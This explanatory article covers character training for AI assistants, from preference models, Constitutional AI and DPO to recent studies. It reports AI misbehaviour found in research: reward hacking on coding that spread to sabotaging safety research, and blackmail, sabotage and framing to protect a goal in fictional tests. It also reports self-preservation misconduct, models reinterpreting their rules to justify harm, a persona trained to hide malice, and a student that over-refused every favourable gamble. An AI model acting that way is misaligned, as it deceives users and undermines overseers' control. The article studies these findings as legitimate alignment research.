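# Rewarding character traits and a consistent persona in the training of AI assistants

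## What it means to train an assistant's character

Character training is the part of an AI assistant's training that aims to give it chosen traits, such as curiosity, warmth, directness or playfulness. Developers write descriptions of the traits they want, score the assistant's answers against them, and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. They do most of this work in private. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) released the first open implementation and described the practice as critical to the industry yet effectively unstudied by academics. *An Introduction to Character Training*, a 2026 lecture by Lambert, still calls it largely unexplored in the public literature.

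Maiya and colleagues describe an assistant's character as affecting both its surface-level behaviour and the values, beliefs and ethics it appears to hold. But an assistant can sound curious without ever looking into anything, and rewarding it for sounding curious will train it to sound more curious. The evidence is mixed on whether character training changes anything deeper than surface behaviour.

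### From predicting text to giving answers

A language model starts as a program that continues text. During pretraining, the developer runs it over an enormous body of writing and adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that it predicts the next word, or piece of a word, more accurately. The resulting base model does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. When someone types "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and a note on the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

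That further training is called post-training, and its first step is usually supervised fine-tuning. The model still learns to predict the next word, but from a much narrower set of example conversations with good answers. This teaches it the form of an answer, but the examples include no worse answers for comparison.

In preference learning, a person or another language model reads two answers to the same message and picks the better one. The choice is between whole answers, whereas fine-tuning works word by word, and the rejected answer gives the model an example of what to avoid. Developers commonly use many such choices to train a second model, a preference model (often called a reward model), which gives any answer a numerical score for quality.

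Reinforcement learning then uses that number as a reward. The model in training, called the policy, writes several answers to a message, and the preference model scores each one. The training procedure adjusts the policy's weights to make the words of the high-scoring answers more likely, and the cycle repeats. The reward doesn't include the reasons for a score, so if a preference model scores an answer highly because of its friendly first sentence, the update makes that sentence more likely, along with some of the rest of the answer.

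A reward can also come from an ordinary program, such as one that runs code against tests. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about training with such rewards, Verma (2026) says that fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste using a learned judge, and reinforcement learning with a program as the checker teaches judgment. Character training falls mostly under preference tuning. As Lambert says in his lecture, it needs no new algorithm, only the usual methods aimed at a more precise target.

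### Trait, disposition, surface marker, persona

A trait is a quality of character that a developer wants an assistant to have. Anthropic's *Claude’s Character* (2024), which describes how the company trained its Claude 3 models, states several in the first person, including "I don't just say what I think [people] want to hear". Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (January 2026) names intellectual curiosity, warmth, playful wit and directness.

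A disposition is a tendency to act in accordance with a trait across situations, including those where nobody mentions the trait or where acting on it has drawbacks. The same disposition can look different in different situations. Anthropic wants Claude's character to stay stable while its tone adapts, becoming more playful in casual conversation and more precise in technical work. A curious assistant might write several paragraphs in a conversation about philosophy but only ask for the log file in a debugging session. A disposition also allows exceptions, and Anthropic did not want Claude 3 to treat its traits as rules it never deviates from. This is sensible, but it makes a disposition harder to measure than a rule, because one exception is little evidence that the disposition is missing.

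A surface marker is a feature of wording or format that often accompanies a trait and that a model can produce without having the trait. "What a fascinating question" is a surface marker of curiosity. Lambert draws a neighbouring distinction between features, by which he means sequences of words a model repeats, and behaviours, which are the way those sequences link together. Developers already work on features directly, he notes, by stripping phrases such as "Certainly" out of the training data. (His behaviours are still patterns of language, so the line he draws falls in a somewhat different place from the one between marker and disposition.)

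Lambert gives an example from the open character-training work in which a model's manner changes much more than its conduct. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B towards several narrow personalities and asked each version where to buy steroids. The sarcastic version jokes about Arnold Schwarzenegger, the poetic one mentions rivers carving stone, and the casual one suggests talking to a healthcare professional. All of them refuse, as the original model did. A few also point towards legal alternatives, which the original did not, but most of the change is in the voice. This single example doesn't show whether the version trained to be caring would also act with care in other situations.

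More often, marker and substance appear together. Lambert compares two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt reply tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The warm one acknowledges that this sounds stressful, then suggests a single practice run, picking the one or two points the audience should remember, and resting. The warm reply is arguably better advice as well as warmer in wording, so a person's preference for it doesn't show which difference mattered. The acknowledgment may also be part of the help for someone in a panic.

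A persona is the character an assistant presents in conversation, including its traits, manner and stated values, as distinct from the software itself. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* explains the difference through pretraining. To predict dialogue and fiction well, a model has to simulate the people who speak in them, and "the Assistant" is one more such character. People can discuss its psychology as they discuss Hamlet's, without supposing that Hamlet is real. On this theory, post-training refines a character that was already within the model's range. Anthropic is confident that the theory captures an important part of how assistants behave, but leaves open how complete it is and whether it will hold as post-training grows. Stated values are text like any other, so an assistant can claim to be curious as easily as it can call a question fascinating.

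### One flawed argument, three answers

Suppose a user writes that their town put a speed camera at each of the ten junctions that had the most crashes last year, and that crashes there are down by a third this year. The user concludes that the cameras clearly work and that the council should buy one for every junction in town. What does the assistant think?

The cameras may well have helped, but the user's figures cannot establish that. Crash counts rise and fall partly by chance, so the ten worst junctions in any single year will include some that just had bad luck. Those would tend to improve the next year with or without a camera, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

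The developer wants a curious assistant and has three answers to score. The *showy answer* begins "What a fascinating question! I love how data can change the way we see our own streets", continues in the same tone, and ends by asking what first got the user interested in traffic. The *plain answer* is only "Did those ten junctions have that many crashes in earlier years too, or was last year unusually bad?" The *combined answer* is "What a fascinating question!" followed by the plain answer, unchanged.

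People can correctly read a typical trait description, such as "the assistant is intellectually curious and delights in learning," and still rank the three answers differently. Someone who reads curiosity as a drive to find things out will put the showy answer last and have no reason to rank either of the other two above the other. Someone who thinks the delight should show will put the combined answer first, and could defend ranking the showy answer above the plain one because the plain one contains no delight. Another reader might prefer the plain answer to both because praising a weak argument before criticizing it misleads the user about its strength.

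It matters which grader does the scoring. The combined answer and the plain answer differ in four words, so a grader's preference for the combined one provides information only about those words. A preference for the plain answer over the showy one is more useful for training, but those two also differ in length and punctuation, and the training procedure has no way to know from the preference alone that it should ignore those differences.

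The developer could describe curiosity more carefully, as asking what would change the conclusion, and most readers would then agree on where the showy answer ranks. But even a perfect ranking of these three answers would not prove that a model is curious. A model that habitually asks about earlier years, whatever the topic, would give the plain answer here by luck. In a harder case, the same user asks only for a persuasive letter to the council, due in an hour, so raising the question would take time and spoil the mood.

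### Why a trait has no answer key

Developers can check a model's arithmetic and code automatically. Seventeen times twenty-four is 408, and a program can compare the model's answer with that number. For code, the developer writes tests and runs them. Nobody can look up which of two poems is better. Lambert illustrates the difference by printing two chatbots' short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asking which is better, then contrasting that with asking who is president of the United States. Character traits have no answer to look up either, and in one respect they are harder to judge than poems, because a reader can see a whole poem but a trait extends to conversations that have not happened yet.

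Reinforcement learning was developed on problems with a clear definition of success, such as winning a game. Lambert observes that a model of human preferences cannot specify a best behaviour in that way. It learns from rankings of whatever answers were available. The winning answer is often better than its rival without being correct in any absolute sense, and training can use a pair in which both answers are wrong. Developers can therefore start improving an assistant's character before anyone can write an ideal answer. But if the policy produces two showy, empty answers to the junction argument, the grader still has to pick one, and the assistant is trained to imitate whichever is less empty.

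Developers can label some comparisons automatically. In mathematics, they can pair a right answer with a wrong one. Lambert gives another example, a request for a goldfish poem in which every sentence starts with the letter g, where a few lines of code can check the constraint. With a character trait, the parts that a simple program can verify tend to be surface markers. For curiosity, a program could check whether the reply contains "fascinating", an exclamation mark or a question mark. The showy answer passes all three checks and the plain answer passes one.

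This problem has a partial solution. Whoever wrote the junction example knows its flaw and can instruct a grader to check whether the assistant asks about earlier years. This gives the grader a kind of answer key for that one message. But it tests only whether the assistant found one particular flaw, and both a curious assistant and an incurious one with a good grounding in statistics would often find it.

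### Why developers train character anyway

Claude 3 was the first model Anthropic trained with character training, a step in which the model ranked its own answers by how well they fit a list of traits. Developers generally train models to avoid harmful statements and tasks. Anthropic's case for character training starts from the idea that the people we admire do more than avoid harm. They are curious, they tell the truth without being unkind, and they see several sides of an issue without becoming overconfident or overcautious.

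Anthropic treats character training as part of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend and in keeping with good values, though it concedes that the training could easily be mistaken for a product feature meant to make conversation more interesting. It reasons that a model's traits determine how it reacts to new and difficult situations and to the range of human opinion. When a user asks about a divisive moral question, for example, a model could adopt the user's view, which Anthropic calls pandering; hold a middle view, which is still one particular view; or claim to have no opinions, which would misrepresent a model that has picked up leanings in training. Anthropic chose to train for honesty about those leanings, together with open-mindedness, and this affects what the model tells users on substantive questions as well as its tone.

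Later work from the same company adds support for this argument. In setting out the persona theory, Anthropic reports that researchers trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks and found that it also began to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. This wider change did not appear when the researchers explicitly asked for the cheating during training. The proposed explanation is that unrequested cheating implies something about the Assistant's character. Anthropic ran the experiment itself and the explanation remains a theory, but if it is roughly right, developers shape a model's character whether or not they intend to. Lambert similarly hypothesizes that all data work on a truly great model will become character training to some degree.

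Many people reported that Claude 3 was more engaging to talk to. Anthropic thought its character training might be part of the reason, though it said this had not been the core goal. It warned that although a model with a better character may be more engaging, being engaging is not the same as having a good character, and an excessive desire to engage would itself be a bad trait. The 2026 constitution refines this point by saying that Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friendship does them good and not out of compulsion.

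Lambert is less convinced that safety is the industry's main motive. He says character training often looks like a tool for retaining users, and the commercial stakes are clear. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, users attached to the old model's personality protested so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers within about a day. Lambert also points out in the textbook that the methods can instil any trait, including bad ones. In its constitution, Anthropic acknowledges that a commercial incentive might affect which traits it brings out in Claude.

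## Writing the list of traits

If a developer wants an assistant to be curious, someone has to describe that trait in writing. The description may be used by the model in training, by a grader comparing two answers, and by other models that write training examples. For Claude 3, the model used the same list of traits to write its answers and to rank them. A description that tells a model how to behave may still leave a grader unsure which answer is better, and most of the choices below involve some trade-off between guiding the model and helping the grader.

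### Broad traits and specific opinions

A trait can be broad, such as caring about evidence, or narrow, such as doubting the value of speed cameras. Anthropic preferred broad traits for Claude 3 where it could. It reasoned that a model that approaches questions of value with discernment can respond to the range of moral views people hold, and that giving it a narrow set of values at the outset makes this harder. Anthropic took no position in the trait list even on whether AI systems are sentient, and described the question as difficult and dependent on unsettled philosophy and evidence.

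A model can do a surprising amount with a very broad instruction. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) recounts a 2023 experiment in which Kundu and colleagues compared detailed constitutions with a single principle, roughly that the AI should do what is good for humanity. The model with the single principle was fairly well aligned, and it detected harmfulness better than a model trained on human feedback. But people agree about harm more than they agree about what curiosity looks like. *Self-CTRL* (2026), a paper on training models to behave as they describe themselves, suggests that a vague rule such as "I aim to be a good and respectful model" may get different verdicts from different judges, while a precise rule should get similar ones. (This is an expectation, not a result.)

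Specific opinions are easier to check, but they don't specify the value behind them. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed this with cheese preferences in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Their method adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which the model is trained on machine-written documents about its specification, the text that sets out how it should behave. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that attributed a set of cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and a second copy on documents that attributed the same preferences to a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same statements, such as "I prefer cream cheese over Brie". Afterwards the first copy favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second endorsed more pro-America positions on economic and cultural questions.

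A narrow rule could teach the wrong value in the same way. Anthropic gives the example of "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics". A model that learns to follow this rule even when it doesn't help the person might generalize from it and come to care more about covering itself than about the person's needs. Anthropic reports no experiment on this example, but it fits the earlier finding that training Claude to cheat at coding changed its conduct elsewhere.

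### Statements about the model and instructions to a grader

Anthropic's older principles for Claude were instructions for comparing answers. Nolan (2026), in Fortune, gives the example of choosing the response that is least racist or sexist. Such an instruction suits a grader, which only has to pick the better of two answers. It gives little help to a model that has to write an answer in character, because it doesn't describe a character. A model can use a first-person trait, such as Claude 3's "I like to try to see things from many different perspectives", both to write answers and to rank them.

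In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested how much the phrasing of a trait matters. The trait they chose, risk aversion, comes from a proposal for dealing with AI agents whose goals differ from ours. People may be able to pay such an agent to cooperate if it strongly prefers a modest, certain payment to a small chance of seizing a great deal.

The target agent is meant to have an exact degree of caution. It values a gain of x dollars at −e^(−0.01x), a curve that is steep near zero and almost flat beyond a few hundred dollars. A coin flip between $100 and nothing is then worth −0.684, the same as a certain $38. The agent should therefore take a certain $39 over the flip but refuse a certain $37. It should also choose a 75% chance of $600 over a certain $5.

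Dhoot and colleagues wrote twelve constitutions for this disposition. Six used statements about the model ("I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control"). The other six turned each statement into a procedure ("Whenever a decision touches the resources under my control", followed by what to do). Within each style, the researchers also varied the number of worked examples and whether the text listed values along the curve.

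The researchers used two copies of the same model for training, a teacher that had the constitution in its instructions and a student that did not. The student answered 960 open-ended questions about risky decisions, such as whether to take a better-paid but less secure job, and training moved its probability for each word towards the teacher's. The researchers then offered the student menus of gambles, a format absent from its training. The table shows the share of choices that matched the target, averaged over the six constitutions in each style.

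| Model | Before training | After training on procedures | After training on statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% | 47% | 51% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10% | 74% | 80% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19% | 30% | 34% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14% | 57% | 80% |

Statements worked better than procedures on all four models, but by a wide margin only on the largest. The amount of training and the choice of model mattered more than the phrasing. Worked examples usually worsened the results, so adding them may not fix a vague trait. Dhoot and colleagues explain the advantage of statements with the persona theory. They argue that "I am risk-averse" is evidence about who the character is, whereas a procedure applies to one kind of situation. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it separately.

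Both styles were in the first person and no grader ranked any answers, so the comparison doesn't show whether "I am" works better than "Choose the response that". It suggests that training carried over to unfamiliar formats, which Dhoot and colleagues tested by placing the decision inside a larger task or making the model act through a software tool. On the two Qwen models, the best character-trained versions matched the target about 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained directly on the menus. On the Gemma models, direct training did as well or better.

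### Counterweights and side effects

A trait described without a limit can be taken too far. An assistant that agrees with everyone fits a description that mentions only open-mindedness. Anthropic's trait for Claude 3 therefore continues "but I'm not afraid to express disagreement" with views it thinks are unethical, extreme or mistaken. The warmth trait is qualified in the same way. Claude wants a warm relationship with people, but also wants them to understand that an AI can't develop deep or lasting feelings for them. These qualifications give a grader grounds for marking down an answer that overdoes the trait, although the grader still has to judge whether the trait or its qualification matters more in a given conversation.

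The risk-aversion constitutions included the qualification "I am risk-averse, not timid", but students did not always learn it in training. Dhoot and colleagues gave the best Gemma-4-31B student a set of favourable gambles that the target agent would accept, and it turned down every one. Its teacher, which had the same constitution in its instructions, accepted them all. When the student could decide how much of a budget to put into a gamble, it typically answered zero, with no calculation. The wording was clear enough for a model that had it in its instructions, but the student had learned the caution without the qualification.

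Another trait limited the caution to the model's own resources. On Gemma-4-12B, cautious choices with a user's money still rose from 23% to an average of 46%. Dhoot and colleagues count this as the preference transferring to a new domain, but given the constitution's wording, it looks more like the caution spreading beyond its intended limit.

Training also made all four models more likely to choose a smaller reward now over a larger one later, which no constitution had specified. On Qwen3.8-27B, the rate rose from 33% to an average of 72%. A control persona, the keeper of a small-town mineral collection, raised it to 53%, so some of the increase came from the training procedure rather than anything about risk. On Gemma-4-31B, the same control had almost no effect, while the risk-averse constitutions raised the rate from 7% to 26%. Scores on a general knowledge test changed little, so a developer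 who checked only capability would have missed the change.

### A short list or a long document

Maiya and colleagues wrote about ten assertions for each persona, and OpenAI has trained towards a list of fifteen beneficial traits. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 is much longer. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts it at over 35,000 tokens, the word pieces that models read. He also reports that Richard Weiss had earlier got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values from memory, and that Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed the company had used the document in training.

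Anthropic wrote the constitution mainly for Claude to read, and spends much of it explaining its reasoning. It grants that rules make a model's behaviour easier to predict, make violations easier to spot, and make it harder to talk the model out of good behaviour. But rules don't cover every situation. Anthropic keeps firm rules mainly for cases where mistakes would be severe, where the model's judgment may not be reliable enough, or where flexibility would give people a reason to manipulate the model. Elsewhere it prefers judgment, partly because it believes rules a model understands generalize better than unexplained ones.

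The constitution's length doesn't help much with any single trait. Its main description of Claude's character gives curiosity one phrase, "an intellectual curiosity that delights in learning and discussing ideas across every domain". In the same sentence, Anthropic balances wit with substance and directness with openness to other views, but doesn't balance curiosity with anything. A grader with only that phrase would be no better able to rank the three answers to the junction argument.

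*Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses its constitution both to create training data and to rank responses. Dividing the document into sections can make it more manageable. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this and giving the model that reviewed each answer only the relevant section.

### Do reasons work better than rules?

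In three fictional tests, Claude Sonnet 4 blackmailed an engineer, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime to protect a goal 22% of the time. To reduce this, Kutasov and colleagues first fine-tuned it on about 10,000 conversations that closely resembled the tests, keeping only those in which the assistant behaved well. The rate fell only to 15%.

The researchers then regenerated the good answers, giving the model extra instructions, for example to acknowledge uncertainty and work openly within established rules. They removed those instructions before training. In these answers, the assistant still declined to misbehave but discussed its ethical reasons more often, and after training on them the rate fell to about 3%. The results were similar when the datasets were trimmed to the same number of conversations. The comparison is imperfect because the extra instructions changed which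 values the answers expressed as well as how much they explained.

In the most efficient dataset, users described ethical dilemmas of their own and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. None of the conversations tested the AI, yet three million tokens of them worked as well as roughly 85 million tokens of conversations modelled on the tests. In the last step of making the dataset, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19 times higher, at 19%.

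In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution together with stories about admirable AIs, and the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The stories narrated the characters' reasons, but the researchers don't know whether that helped. Any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have had the same effect.

These experiments put the reasons into the training examples. Li and colleagues varied the description itself, which is closer to the choice a writer of traits faces. They wrote three specifications of the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one also explained the values behind them, and one added detailed subrules until it was as long as the explained version. They then trained models on equal amounts of material from each.

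Adding either explanations or subrules to the bare rules reduced misconduct. Explanations helped most clearly with what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its own rules to justify a harmful act. In Qwen2.5-32B, explanations cut the rate of policy misuse from 20% to 2%, while subrules cut it to 12%. In Qwen3-32B, the rate fell from 6% to zero with explanations and to 2% with subrules. Explanations therefore worked fairly clearly better than bare rules, but their advantage over subrules was smaller.

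Li and colleagues also tested the whole method on a specification about self-preservation. Training on the documents and then fine-tuning on ordinary conversations reduced misconduct from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on conversations with written-out reasoning, without the documents, reduced it only to 48% and 14%, respectively. But with far more fine-tuning data, Qwen3-32B's misconduct fell close to zero without the documents, so part of the documents' benefit may be that the model needs fewer examples.

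The evidence for giving reasons is promising but narrow. Both studies come from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, and both measure safety, not curiosity or warmth. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) later found that giving gpt-oss-20b a reason for its rules made little difference.

### Rewriting a description of curiosity

The description from the junction example, "the assistant is intellectually curious and delights in learning", names a feeling and no conduct. A better version might read:

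> I like to find out what's true. When someone brings me a claim or a problem, I look for whatever could change the answer, and I ask about it or check it myself. If knowing more wouldn't change how I help, I don't ask. When someone is in a hurry, I do what they need first and raise a doubt only if ignoring it could hurt them. When someone is grieving or just wants a quick fact, I set my curiosity aside for the moment.

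Under this version, the showy junction answer ranks last and the other two tie. It also covers the harder case of the letter due in an hour, where the assistant should write the letter and add one line warning that a councillor may ask about crashes in earlier years. If the user asks how many metres are in a mile, the assistant should give only the number.

One weakness of the rewrite is that most of its sentences tie an action to a situation, much like the procedures that did worse in the risk-aversion study. A developer could give the model the opening statement with a short explanation of why it matters, and give the situations only to the grader. This division is reasonable, but none of these studies tested it.

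The grader could also start rewarding any question, useful or not, because spotting a question is easier than judging whether it is useful. For Claude 3, Anthropic's researchers closely checked how each trait changed the model's behaviour and adjusted the list by hand. For curiosity, researchers would read the questions the trained model asks and revise the trait's description if the answers rarely affect what the model does next.

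## Turning the list into preference data

Preference learning works by comparing answers, so a developer with a list of traits needs some answers that fit the traits well and some that fit them badly. Claude 3 produced nearly all of this material itself.

Anthropic describes four steps. Claude first wrote messages that a user might send, such as questions about values or about Claude itself, with each message relevant to a trait. Anthropic then showed Claude the list of traits, and Claude wrote several answers to each message in keeping with them. Next, Claude ranked its answers by how well they fitted its character. Finally, Anthropic trained a preference model on the results.

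If the trait is curiosity, one message might be the argument about speed cameras, and the answers might include the showy, plain and combined ones, which make three pairs. The rewritten description of curiosity settles two of those pairs but leaves the plain and combined answers tied, and a strict ranking doesn't allow ties. If Claude has to rank one above the other, it can base its choice only on the four words "What a fascinating question!", and that choice then counts as much in training as either of the other two pairs.

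Maiya and colleagues note that the leading laboratories have not disclosed full details of the procedure. Anthropic's account leaves out how many messages and answers Claude wrote, how the ranking instruction was worded, and whether Claude judged fit against one trait or the whole list. The account also ends with the preference model. Anthropic calls the method a variant of its earlier technique, Constitutional AI, in which reinforcement learning follows the preference model, so Claude 3 presumably went through that step too.

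Anthropic says this training needs no human feedback. That is true of the data, but human researchers did check each trait's effect on behaviour. Because they checked the trained model rather than individual rankings, they would notice a ranking mistake only if Claude made it often enough to change how the model behaved.

### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted to train an assistant to be harmless without asking people to label harmful answers. They wrote 16 short principles and a few worked examples. In the first stage, a language model critiqued and revised answers to improve them. In the second, it compared answers to produce preferences. Claude 3's self-ranking derives from this second stage.

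For critique and revision, the researchers gave a model trained only to be helpful messages designed to provoke harmful answers. In their example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app for it. The researchers asked the model to identify what was harmful in its answer, then to rewrite the answer without the harm, and the new version advised against the idea. They repeated this four times for each message, drawing a principle at random each time. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, without ranking any answers against each other.

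The critiques mattered less than the rewriting. They were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models did about as well when the researchers skipped them and asked for a rewrite directly. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow. But if a rewrite can improve a response even when the critique is wrong, the critique is a poor guide to what the model will learn from the rewrite.

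In the comparison stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each message. A separate language model, called the feedback model, received the conversation, one of the principles, and the two answers as options A and B. One principle told it to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers used the probabilities it assigned to "A" and "B" as the label, so a label could be 70% for A rather than simply A. They trained a preference model on these labels and on human judgments of helpfulness, and then trained the assistant with reinforcement learning.

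These graded labels worked much better than plain wins and losses. Bai and colleagues suspect this is because the feedback model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated: when it gave an answer a 70% chance of being better, that answer was better about 70% of the time. When the feedback model wrote out its reasoning first, it usually gave one answer a probability close to 100%, and assistants trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. Limiting those probabilities to between 40% and 60% produced better results.

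For Claude 3, Anthropic replaced principles about harm with character traits. It also had Claude rank its own answers, whereas the feedback model in 2022 was usually a pretrained model that hadn't been trained as an assistant. Kutasov and colleagues still used critique and revision for their ethical-advice data, with Claude rewriting each answer to fit the constitution.

### From rankings to scores

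To learn a preference model's scores from comparisons, developers commonly assume that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the difference between their scores. This is the Bradley–Terry model, in which r is an answer's score:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The developer trains the preference model to minimize the loss, −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)), averaged over all the pairs. The loss is large when the model scores the losing answer higher than the winner.

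A preference model's predictions depend only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same message. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a message leaves all the predictions unchanged. A preference model trained on Claude's rankings therefore has no threshold score above which an answer counts as curious. A score of 4 means only that the answer will probably rank above one that scores 3 on the same message.

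The formula may also explain why moderate labels helped. With a plain win as the label, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows, so training always favors a wider gap. With a label of 60%, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 0.41 and rises beyond that, so the resulting preference model should give less extra reward for an extreme answer. The plain and combined answers tie, so a label of 50% would train the preference model to score them equally.

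### Training on the pairs directly

Reinforcement learning with a preference model is laborious because it requires a second model and many rounds of scoring. Rafailov and colleagues developed direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the preference pairs.

They start from the usual goal of reinforcement learning with a preference model, which is to earn a high reward without moving too far from a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy as it was at the start. The limit is there because the preference model's scores are reliable only for answers similar to those it was trained on. A number called β (beta) sets how heavily the policy is penalized for moving away. For a given message, the policy that strikes the best balance gives each answer y the probability

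π(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability for the answer, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy starts from the reference model's habits and tilts them towards answers with a higher reward. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Calculating Z would mean adding up a term for every possible answer, which is impractical. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same message, and Z is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that uses only the policy and the reference model:

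loss = −log sigmoid(β × [log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))])

Each logarithm inside the brackets is a log-ratio, which measures how much more likely the policy has become to write that answer. The log-ratio multiplied by β replaces the preference model's score.

Suppose the plain junction answer is the chosen one, the showy answer is the rejected one, and β is 0.1. Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is 0.693. If training moves the log-ratios to +5 for the plain answer and −5 for the showy one, the margin becomes 0.1 × (5 + 5) = 1.0 and the loss falls to 0.313. A log-ratio of +5 makes the whole plain answer about 148 times as likely as before. The answer has about twenty word pieces, so each piece becomes about 28% more likely on average.

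| Log-ratio of chosen answer | Log-ratio of rejected answer | Margin | Predicted chance that the chosen answer wins | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.693 |
| +5 | −5 | 1.0 | 73% | 0.313 |
| −2 | −12 | 1.0 | 73% | 0.313 |
| +20 | −20 | 4.0 | 98% | 0.018 |

With log-ratios of −2 and −12, the loss is the same as in the worked example, but the policy has become about seven times less likely to write the plain answer. DPO lowers the loss by widening the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can make both answers less likely as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

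Training also gives less weight to pairs the policy already gets right. Each pair's weight is proportional to the predicted chance that the rejected answer wins, which is 50% at the start, 27% at a margin of 1 and about 2% at a margin of 4. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model's output could degenerate.

DPO has no more information than reinforcement learning about which words made an answer better, because a log-ratio covers the whole answer.

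*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists DPO's advantages as much simpler implementation and more stable training. In the original experiments, with models of up to six billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as standard reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarizing and holding a dialogue, but those tasks are fairly different from training character. Basic DPO also uses a fixed set of pairs, so nothing scores the new kinds of answer a model starts to write as it changes.

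### How Open Character Training makes its pairs

Maiya and colleagues built their open version of character training around DPO. They wrote constitutions by hand for 11 personas and revised the wording after testing early models. The personas included sarcastic, poetic, loving and sycophantic ones, and a "misaligned" one that hides malice in helpful-looking advice. The team trained three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, separately on each persona.

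Some of the messages came from LIMA, a public collection of general requests. The researchers also wrote several messages for each statement in each constitution and had a larger Llama model produce many more like them. These targeted messages greatly reduced the amount of training data needed.

A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered each message with the constitution in its instructions. The instructions also described the assistant as a new AI system with a deep desire to express its traits, which made the teacher take on the persona more readily. The researchers also wrote the opening of the teacher's private reasoning, a sentence about making sure the response fitted its traits. They removed the instructions and the reasoning before training. The student, the small model being trained, answered the same message without the constitution. Each pair used the teacher's answer as the chosen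 response and the student's as the rejected one.

So nobody ranks the answers, which avoids a grader's mistakes but also means that no grader checks whether the chosen answer is better. The rejected answer is one written without the constitution, and it may show the trait well. If a developer used this method for curiosity and the student happened to ask about crashes in earlier years, that question would still go into the data as an example of what to avoid.

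The answers in a pair also come from different models, which have their own habits of length, layout and phrasing. If GLM 4.5 Air tends to write longer paragraphs than Llama, for example, then longer paragraphs distinguish the chosen answers from the rejected ones, and DPO trains Llama to write them whether or not the constitution has anything to do with length. The developer can't tell from the pairs how much of the change comes from the persona and how much from the teacher. One remedy would be to have the teacher write the rejected answers as well, without the constitution, so that its general habits appear on both sides. (Some stylistic differences would remain, since a constitution can change a model's style as well as its substance.)

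Claude 3's pairs avoid most of this problem because one model, which had been shown the traits, wrote all the answers. The answers in a pair are therefore more alike, and the ranking is more likely to depend on a relevant difference. But similar answers are harder to rank correctly, and Claude 3's method relies on Claude's judgment to rank them. The open method gets dependable labels because the answers it compares differ in many ways.

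Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO for pairs in which the reference model, or one much like it, wrote both answers. For pairs from other sources, they recommend first fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen answers. Maiya and colleagues instead added a small term to the loss that directly raises the probability of the chosen answer, and another that penalizes divergence from the original model. They included the first term to improve generalization, but it also helps prevent both answers from becoming less likely.

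In their work on risk aversion, Dhoot and colleagues didn't use pairs, and their teacher was a copy of the student, which removes the difference in habits between two models. All four models followed the constitution when it was in their instructions, but the training worked better for some than for others. The Gemma students came close to matching their teachers, while the Qwen students improved early and then levelled off well short of theirs.

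Pairs made by a teacher can change the substance of a model's answers as well as their style. The misaligned constitution calls for plausible but misleading advice, and many of the teacher's answers to LIMA's questions therefore contained subtle errors. The models trained on them mostly did worse on standard tests, with larger drops on tests that involved recalling facts.

### What the introspective stage adds

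After DPO, Maiya and colleagues had each model write about itself and then fine-tuned it on the results. One reason to do this is that the DPO data contains little explicit description of the persona. The teacher had instructions not to disclose or comment on its traits, so a teacher playing a sarcastic persona would answer sarcastically without describing itself as sarcastic.

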